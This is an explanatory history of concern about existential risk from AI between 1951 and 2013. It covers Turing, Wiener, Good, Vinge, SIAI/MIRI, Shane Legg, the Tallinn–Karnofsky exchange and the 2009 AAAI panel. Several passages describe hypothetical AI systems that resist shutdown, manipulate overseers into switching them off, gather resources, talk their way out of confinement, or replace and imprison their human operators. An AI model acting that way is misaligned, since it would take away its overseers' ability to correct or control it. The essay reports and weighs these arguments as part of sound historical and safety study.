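# How long AI researchers have worried about existential risk from AI, and how seriously they were taken, from 2009 to 2026

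## What the concern is, and who voiced it before 2009

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Scientists voiced parts of this concern in the 1950s, decades before the founding of the companies that some critics now accuse of inventing it. Many people first heard of the idea in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, warned of it in public.

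How old an idea is does not show how many researchers shared it at a given time or whether it is correct. For example, a radio talk from 1951 is not evidence that computer scientists were worried at the time.

### The argument in four steps

The core argument is that machines may become more intelligent than people and have goals that differ from ours. Most goals give a capable machine a reason to gain control over its surroundings, and people may then no longer be able to correct it.

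The concern is about machines more capable than a chess or translation program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. This definition goes back to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and leaves open how a superintelligence would be built. Many versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve very fast and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument does not depend on an explosion, since machines could also surpass people through slow progress, but an explosion would leave much less time to notice a mistake.

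Alignment means making an AI system act according to the values or intentions of the people it is meant to serve. Bostrom argues that high intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. His "orthogonality thesis", as Burden et al. (2023) explain in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, holds that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it can make more of them by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. Setting a modest target does not solve the problem. A system told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting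 and to turn the planet into counting machinery.

The same system has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. This reasoning also applies to other goals, since a machine that is switched off cannot cure a disease or win a game, and extra resources help with nearly everything. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

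Loss of control, the last step in the chain, is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off an AI system. An off switch is hard to design for a system that chooses whatever action scores highest on a numerical scale. Nate Soares and colleagues later examined this problem, and Burden et al. summarise it. If shutdown scores too low, the system resists it. If shutdown scores too high, the system has an incentive to make its overseers press the button. If the designers set the score so that the system is indifferent to shutdown, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever the result falls short of the best.

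Much of this concern depends on the idea that an AI would single-mindedly maximise a score. Burden et al. note that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave like that, and that it remains unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would have to. It is therefore possible to accept that machines may surpass people and still doubt that they would seek control.

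### Statements from 1951 to 1993

Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), collected the early statements in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that begins in 1863. That year, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to "hold the real supremacy over the world" and proposed destroying them all. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. The timeline shows who gave warnings and when, but it cannot show how rare they were.

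Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, discussed thinking machines twice on British radio. The BBC broadcast the first talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May 1951. In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing supposed that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) reports that he thought the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and likely to arrive within the next millennium if it arrived at all. The other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", was part of a discussion programme made in Manchester. In the sentence that later writers quote most, Turing said that "we should have to expect the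 machines to take control", though he did not add there that humanity would die out.

Norbert Wiener, professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came closer to explaining how a machine could escape human control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) described programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat their programmer with strategies he had not foreseen. To stop a machine in time, a person has to receive information about its behaviour and understand it, and Wiener worried that a fast enough machine would finish first. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

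Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants. Wiener also compared the machine to a slave whose master demands both full intelligence and full obedience, and he thought that the two demands "do not go together". By 1960 he had described two of the four steps: goals that miss what people meant, and correction that comes too late.

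The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war. In a 1959 text that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". The important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), is the standard reference for the intelligence explosion, and it emphasizes urgency more than danger. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

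Good wrote about the danger again in 1970. He called for an association to study it and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He did not trust an off switch to keep people safe, because the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be well paid. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, have them imprisoned. He concluded that people had to watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians.

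In 1966, Cade argued that a nation that built a superhuman machine would want its advice on policy. Withholding information would spoil the advice, but giving the machine all the information would amount to handing over the country. Some nation would eventually do so, Cade reasoned, because a nation led by such a machine would outcompete the rest. In this argument, people give up control under pressure from rivals, without the machine having to seize it.

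In the 1980s, established AI scientists wrote about the concern. One was Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) imagined that people would one day tell computers what they wanted and let the programs decide how to achieve it. He warned that the more freedom a program had in choosing its methods, the more likely it was to misread the goal without anyone noticing until it was too late. He added that people do not know their own wishes as well as they think. The "ultimate risk" would come with programs built to make themselves ever more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to place their goals ahead of ours.

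The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he still favored developing them. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that people had very little choice, because a deadly virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later and only a rapidly growing and competent culture could hope to survive such things.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly after. By "singularity" he meant the point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. He considered the physical extinction of the human race possible if people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity. He doubted that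 confinement would work, and compared it to a person being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner could surely offer "helpful advice" that would also lead to their own release.

### From essays to organisations, 2000 to 2008

Not everyone who adopted Vinge's term "singularity" shared his fears. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it. But a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of *Wired* magazine that April, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". For Joy, AI was one part of a wider fear about technology. Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy called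 for a broader public discussion and raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily give up some lines of research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer, took nearly the reverse course in the same year. He and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build safe advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI able to rewrite itself would quickly become superintelligent and would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought this power was unavoidable, but that people could still influence whether the machine would be "Friendly", his word for benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. He later proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a standard for its values, meaning that the machine should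 act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes agree. He did not settle how much agreement this requires.

SIAI later turned from building AI to the safety problems that other people's AI would pose. Burden et al. could not establish when this happened, and Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. The founding of SIAI is a questionable start date for organised worry about AI, because its founders set out to build AI and hoped it would bring enormous benefits.

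Bostrom approached the subject from philosophy. One of his early papers, "How Long before Superintelligence?" (1998), was a forecast, so lukeprog left it out of the timeline of risk arguments. In other papers, Bostrom treated a superintelligence as a rational agent pursuing a goal and considered what could go wrong. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where researchers studied the question alongside other large questions about humanity's prospects.

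Good had more or less assumed that the machine he described would protect itself from being switched off. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that this tendency follows from having a goal at all. He listed several "basic AI drives": a goal-seeking system will tend to preserve itself, improve itself, behave rationally, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources. Bostrom later elaborated the idea as "instrumental convergence".

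None of this made the subject respectable. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to human survival, *Our Final Century*, still placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe. He likened belief in a coming singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden et al., who take the risk seriously, find his scepticism reasonable because the claims he was judging were speculation, with no formal framework or observations to support them.

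### Whom to count

How long AI researchers have worried about existential risk from AI depends on who counts as an AI researcher. Minsky and Moravec were AI scientists by any standard, and Omohundro was a computer scientist who wrote about AI. Turing and Wiener were mathematicians whose work fed into the field. Good was a statistician, Joy was a software engineer, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Yudkowsky held no academic post. Most of the calls for action came from these last four. Good proposed an association, Joy urged restraint, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom each founded an institute. Minsky's warning appeared at the back of a novel, and Moravec advised going ahead with the technology.

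From 2009 onwards it helps to keep three groups apart.

- **Mainstream AI scientists** work in universities and company laboratories and publish in the field's main journals and conferences, mostly on particular problems such as vision, language or planning. Individual members had voiced the concern by 1984. How many agreed with them, a handful of quotations cannot tell.
- **The small group openly pursuing AGI** wanted to build a machine with general, human-like intelligence and said so. SIAI belonged here at first, by its aims.
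- **Outside advocates** are the philosophers, independent writers and donors who argued that the danger deserved attention or money. Bostrom is the clearest case before 2009.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Yudkowsky was an outsider to academic AI who set out to build an AI, so a critic and an admirer could put him in different groups and both describe him accurately.

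## The people who were worried, 2009 to 2013

In 2009 the people who openly worried about existential risk from AI formed a small network around two organisations, SIAI in the San Francisco Bay Area and FHI in Oxford. They met at an annual conference and argued on blogs. The best known were philosophers, writers and programmers. A few wanted to build AGI themselves. One of them, Shane Legg, had a doctorate in AI and soon co-founded DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014.

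### About twenty people in the South Bay

Katja Grace, who would later run surveys of AI researchers, came across the group in 2008, soon after her first degree, when she was deciding how best to use her life. She had read Yudkowsky's case for working on AI risk and tried to reach him for a clearer version. In the Bay Area she met a handful of people who shared his view, and one of them urged her to put AI ahead of the causes she then preferred, such as climate change. In 2009, still not very convinced, she went to stay with them for a few months and argued about it a lot. She remembers about twenty people in the southern Bay Area, and many more who commented on the blogs.

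Grace wrote down this personal recollection long afterwards to show that company leaders did not invent the concern. It covers worried people of any profession in one district, so we can't use it to estimate how many AI researchers shared the worry.

The blogs mattered because most of the arguments appeared there. Yudkowsky wrote first on *Overcoming Bias*, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then, starting in 2009, on LessWrong, a forum for readers who wanted to reason better. Over about two years he wrote a long series of essays, many about common errors of judgment. He told the mathematician John Baez that he had written them largely to make a sensible discussion of Friendly AI possible. People discussing the subject can go wrong about AI, morality, very powerful agents and ideal worlds in the same conversation, and he thought a single error could ruin the conclusion.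 He estimated that the essays would take a month or more to read. He also wanted careless AI projects to look stupid rather than dangerous, because he thought danger attracted ambitious people.

Members of this network disagreed in public. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at book length over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson, a research associate of FHI, doubted it, but MIRI still published the exchange. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who advised SIAI, rejected its position in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

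Many of them met once a year at the Singularity Summit. Grace first attended in 2009, when the Summit was in its fourth year, and found it lively and full of people who were thinking seriously about the future of AI. The talks also covered topics other than the dangers of AI. On 3 October 2009, a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) heard a speaker argue that there is an upper bound on possible intelligence, and that at least some AGI research had become a form of science. The reporter seriously doubted the first claim and considered the second a revealing admission about everything that had come before.

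Private donors paid for much of this. Brian and Sabine Atkins were SIAI's early funders in 2000, according to McGill's *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (2025), a blogger's list of paraphrased facts and a weak source. The investor Peter Thiel followed in 2005, and according to the same list he founded the Summit with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil in 2006. The database LittleSis also lists Thiel as the conference's funder.

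### What the institutes did

FHI gave the subject a place in academia. Grace liked to visit it, and in 2011 she started a doctorate in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, hoping to qualify for a job at a place like it. Bostrom spent part of these years putting his claims in a form other philosophers could attack. In 2012 he set out the orthogonality thesis and its exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By 2011 he was also working on a book that sorted future systems into "oracles", which answer questions, "genies", which fulfil wishes, and "sovereigns", which act in the world under an open-ended mandate.

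SIAI, which was renamed MIRI in 2013, held workshops on mathematical problems that its staff thought a safe AGI would raise. In October 2013 they described this work to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a conversation later published by Open Philanthropy (2013). One result, from a November 2012 workshop, concerned how a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Karnofsky asked whether such mathematics would directly improve the outcome of AI or was meant to attract the right people. He suggested that MIRI was trying to do both, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed, saying he had "never held out much hope" of walking up to a stranger's AGI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make it safe. Grace worked at MIRI for a semester in 2013 and measured how quickly algorithms had improved in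 several areas of computer science, as a basis for forecasts about AI.

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It studied AI alongside biotechnology and other threats. Rees disliked the singularity movement, so his involvement is some evidence that a person could dislike it and still want scholars to study the danger from AI.

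### Shane Legg, an AI researcher who held the concern

Legg is the clearest case in this period of a trained AI researcher who took the risk seriously before he had a company to promote. According to a profile in TIME, his interest began when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. The book led him to forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he took the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003.

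Shane Legg defended his thesis in Lugano, Switzerland, on 17 June 2008, according to the university's announcement (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). His adviser was Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, a mathematical model of the best possible agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can compute this, but the model lets researchers prove things about very intelligent machines before anyone can build one. Legg used it to define a general measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more.

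The last chapter discusses whether such machines could exist. Legg wrote that the topic was "almost taboo" among researchers, and that most of them were very sceptical that they would see truly intelligent machines in their lifetime. He argued that if the brain is a machine, it is unlikely to be the best one possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, whereas a supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts. A nerve fibre carries signals at up to 75 metres per second, and a wire on a microchip carries them 4 million times faster.

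He also gave a crude estimate of the computing power of the human cortex. Its 10¹⁴ connections, each working about 100 times a second, would perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, and engineers were already designing computers of that speed. If the estimate was 100 times too low, the wait for a fast enough computer would be about ten years. Legg admitted that nobody would know the true requirement until a simulation succeeded, and he did not claim to show that superintelligence was coming. He argued that its implications for humanity would be so immense that even a small probability of it made it important to start thinking seriously about such machines. The Canadian branch of SIAI awarded him a $10,000 prize for his work.

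Legg shared SIAI's fear but disagreed with its plan, which, as he understood Yudkowsky, was to solve Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. In undated comments addressed to Yudkowsky and his readers, Legg objected that people who work on safety without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also thought someone else would probably build a powerful AGI before SIAI solved Friendliness, because SIAI was one small group among many, had set itself a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods. Most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it. He thought even a machine that would probably kill everyone was better than one whose builders had never considered safety,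 which almost certainly would.

In 2009 he turned this into a proposal on his blog. He wrote that SIAI was betting everything on one heavily constrained approach. He thought it should instead act like a venture capital firm by backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that stalled, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, he argued, SIAI should focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

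Legg presented the problem to an audience of 50 at Birkbeck College in London on Halloween 2009. Wood (2009) reported the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second), and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms modelled on layered neural networks and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. On his last slide, he added that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. The two ways out Wood saw were to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thought very hard, or to find reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless.

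Legg gave his most precise answers in 2011, when a LessWrong member emailed a fixed set of questions to AI experts. He put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or disaster held back research. At the end of that year he again left his forecast unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely date of 2025.

Asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly, Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, and that technology would likely play a part, but that this could take a million years. For extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Later writers who quote these numbers as his forecast of doom leave out his doubt and the condition that AI was built badly. He was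 more definite about long-lasting human suffering, which he thought quite unlikely because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

He nevertheless ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He expected that the people who understood a human-level system would scale it up before the machine began to improve itself. He thought this self-improvement could be very fast or could prove impossible.

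He saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" in requiring researchers to make AI provably safe before they build AGI. They did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he thought an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". Much more money would help, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI within their own lifetimes. He considered awareness of the risk too low but was wary of raising it, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be secretly panicking, and an arms race could follow.

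### How DeepMind met its first backers

By then Legg had co-founded DeepMind. He had met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both did research, and they started the company with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. According to TIME, its mission was to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's other problems. Legg was worried about the risks of AI before they founded the company.

DeepMind's founders looked for money in the community that Legg already knew. A reviewer of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, writes in *Book Review* that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection and also with inspiring one of the founders.

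Hassabis told the New York Times, according to Business Insider, that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same number of points but have different strengths. Thiel asked him to come back the next day with his co-founders and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

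Tallinn also became a DeepMind shareholder. In reply to a claim that he and Peter Thiel had funded the company, he explained that he had taken no part in the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Legg kept raising the subject at DeepMind. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he recalled often talking to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what risks it could bring, partly to see how they reacted. He said many of them found such talk "completely bonkers". By his account, then, DeepMind brought the concern to people who were building AI, at least those willing to take the job.

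### Jaan Tallinn and the case for giving money

Tallinn tried to persuade people with money and influence outside AI. In May and June 2011 he discussed SIAI with Karnofsky, who was assessing whether it deserved support. They jointly edited the record of their phone call, and the emails that followed show where they disagreed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his situation to having a terminal disease, in which doing nothing is worse than working on a cure too early. He had first learned of the problem from SIAI, and he found that AI developers were not necessarily aware of it. But he quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Tallinn knew of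 only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted.

Karnofsky replied that designing safety tools in 2011 was like designing Facebook before the internet. He thought people with better computers would probably come to understand intelligence far better, which would make SIAI's work obsolete before it was needed. Tallinn had compared the task to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that trying to defuse it could set it off. He also thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

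The main question in the emails was whether a very intelligent system has to act at all. Karnofsky imagined one that works like Google Maps. The user enters a goal, and the program predicts the results of every possible action, displays the best plan and stops. Such a program could far exceed human ability without rewriting its own code or doing anything in the world. It would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious owner, but research on Friendliness would not help against such a person.

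Tallinn answered that the program was only a small step away from one that acts, because somebody could add a simple loop that repeatedly asks for the best action and carries it out. His example was a loop that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. If several groups owned such systems, each would be under pressure to stop waiting for a human between steps. The owner could also ask the program how to improve itself, which Tallinn thought was the easiest gain available.

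Karnofsky accepted that the loop would probably be easy to add, but he did not think a sensible owner would want it. An owner bent on power would pursue superweapons directly, without first letting the system change itself beyond recognition. He also doubted that self-improvement would be easy, because evolution had shaped human powers of prediction through millions of years of real-world trial and error, which a machine could not quickly repeat. Tallinn suspected that a program with this limitation would not be a true AGI.

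By mid-June 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn had narrowed their disagreement but not settled it. Karnofsky valued such discussions but thought that SIAI had picked an unhelpful part of the subject. He would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the arguments, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among "people who ought to know better than I". A donor looking for such a consensus had little to go on, because by Tallinn's count only a handful of groups were working on the problem.

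On 30 August 2011, Tallinn told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would create AI in the near future, and that he feared it would wipe them out. A physicist in the audience responded the next day in the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She expected AI to take much longer, doubted that an intelligent species would destroy life without a reason, and was not sure why she should mind if something more intelligent replaced humanity. Readers raised the argument about a machine that makes paperclips in the comments. She was not persuaded, but she granted that Tallinn had raised a good point.

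### Effective altruism and a student in Montreal

The concern found a more receptive audience in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Yudkowsky had already made an argument to Baez that suited them. He said that millions of people were working on the environment and almost nobody on some of the risks that could end intelligent life, so one more person would achieve more by joining the neglected cause. The argument depended on the risk being real and on one more person being able to reduce it, and Karnofsky doubted both.

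Grace also recalls attending a weekend in Britain in 2013 at which the Centre for Effective Altruism held a debate between global poverty, animal welfare and extinction risk. On balance, the audience moved towards extinction risk. Extinction risk covers more than AI, but her account suggests how such an audience could come to the subject by comparing causes, without any background in computing.

Grace joined MIRI properly in 2014. Most people around her believed the danger was at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to start work on it so early. She looked for precedents in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, and in the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep early research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Also in 2014, she co-founded AI Impacts, a project to answer questions about the future of AI.

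David Krueger brought the concern to deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. He first heard of neural networks in 2009, as a student in a neuroscience programme, in a five-minute lecture that ended with the conventional view that they did not work. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

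In late 2012, Krueger watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course. Hinton's team had just won the leading image recognition competition by a wide margin. The course included a demonstration of a network writing text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it included plausible new words. Krueger now thought that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away, and he decided to join a deep learning group.

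He became worried partly through his own reasoning. He expected competition to push people into gradually replacing themselves with AI, just as it already pushed them into other things nobody wanted. He also knew the arguments from what he calls obscure corners of the internet. They never quite convinced him that a superintelligent system would necessarily want to take over the world, but he saw many reasons why reckless or negligent people might build one that did.

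Krueger began his master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few strong deep learning groups of the time. He expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about the risk. As he remembers it, a few did look forward to AI replacing humanity, and most had not thought about the risk.

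## How other AI researchers judged them, 2009 to 2013

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, when he was president of the field's leading scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Its members were sceptical of the concern about existential risk, and their view was the closest the field came to an official opinion on it in these years.

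### The AAAI panel

Horvitz wanted AI scientists to respond to fears that were growing outside their field. He told the New York Times that something new had happened in the past five to eight years: "Technologists are replacing religion." On its page about the study, AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and films about machines that escape control, and promised that the panel would address both the myths and the "potential realities" behind such anxieties.

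The 25 panellists were established researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all known for work on machine learning or robotics, and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. None came from SIAI or FHI. The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe led the one on disruptive advances, though it ended up dealing mostly with shorter-term problems. David Waltz led the one on ethics and law.

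After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the panellists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose the place mainly because it was pleasant, but also to recall the biologists' meeting of 1975. They thought the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on research, soon after they had learned to modify genes, whereas AI had advanced steadily, at a pace its own scientists called somewhat disappointing. Some panellists felt any urgency came from non-experts, and pointed to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

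Six panel members presented the results in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, at IJCAI, the field's main international conference (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The interim report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), followed in August. They treated utopia and catastrophe as two versions of the same "radical" view, held by futurists and science-fiction authors. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

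McAllester's subgroup also suggested that AI scientists tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and draw attention back to nearer-term problems that people could act on.

The panel did support some research that people worried about AI also wanted. Its members agreed on the value of more work to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex systems, to avoid surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and expected technical work to show how likely one was and what risks it carried. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's advice on public outreach, since people can't be very confident that an event is improbable before anyone has clearly defined it.

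Horvitz and Selman gave very little argument for the scepticism. They mentioned a "rationale" for the scientists' comfort but did not explain it. They did not discuss Omohundro's argument about "basic AI drives" or publish any vote or probabilities. The closest they came to giving a reason was a remark about slow progress, which is relevant to when advanced AI might arrive but hardly to whether people could control it. The document was a summary ahead of a fuller report, but AAAI's page on the study lists only the chairs' report and a set of slides. The panel is therefore good evidence of what leading AI researchers believed in 2009, but it gives little reason to think they were right.

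The panellists did not all agree. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, recounts a chat after the newspaper coverage with McAllester, who led the subgroup on radical outcomes. He would not give a date, but he thought that computers could outthink humans within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually. He therefore expected one of the main ingredients of a radical outcome, but not necessarily harm.

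The panel's other worries were more immediate. Its members feared that criminals or hostile governments would build malicious software that could learn about individuals over a long time and then secretly act against them, though the panel knew of no such case yet. They also asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly damage, and how people would react to machines that appeared to have feelings.

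The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) made the meeting sound more alarming. It opened with a robot that could plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and armed drones. Further down, it reported the same finding as the chairs' report, that the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences", though the headline alone suggested nearly the opposite.

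In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's effects, with a new report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the study's topics and asked whether it was possible and how it might happen. He still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to do more harm than the things people feared, and he worried that premature anxiety might slow or stop important research. But he wanted studies that could either show the danger to be infeasible or find ways to reduce it.

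### Alexander Kruel's interviews

The AAAI panel published a shared conclusion but no individual views. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong member who questioned Legg, began collecting individual researchers' views by email. He told them that he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI, and that he was writing for a community blog. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a later summary, counts 37 experts and gives 2012 as the probable end of the series. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates it from 2011 to 2013.

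Respondents were asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Among the twenty who gave all three dates, the median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

Another question was the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Pat Hayes, a longtime researcher on common-sense reasoning, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin of the University of Maryland put it at 0.001, Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories below 1%, and Peter Gacs near 1%. J. Storrs Hall thought extinction unlikely but conceivable. The most probable cause, in his view, was that one military would build an AI into a doomsday device and another would call its bluff. At the other extreme, Michael Dyer considered it 100% certain that humans would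 lose their dominance, and thought they would avoid extinction only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. AI Impacts concludes that most respondents found extinction implausible.

Hayes was one of the few who gave reasons at any length. He denied that intelligence was a single quantity that could be measured like sea level, so he found the idea of "human-level" AI meaningless. He did not expect runaway self-improvement either, because he thought a program that learns remains the same program, just as people who learn become better informed but not more intelligent. He also saw no reason why a very intelligent machine would want anything. He pictured it as an unworldly scholar that answers questions and has neither ambitions nor the means to pursue them. Karnofsky had described a similar machine to Tallinn, and Tallinn's objection that somebody could easily make it act applies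 here too.

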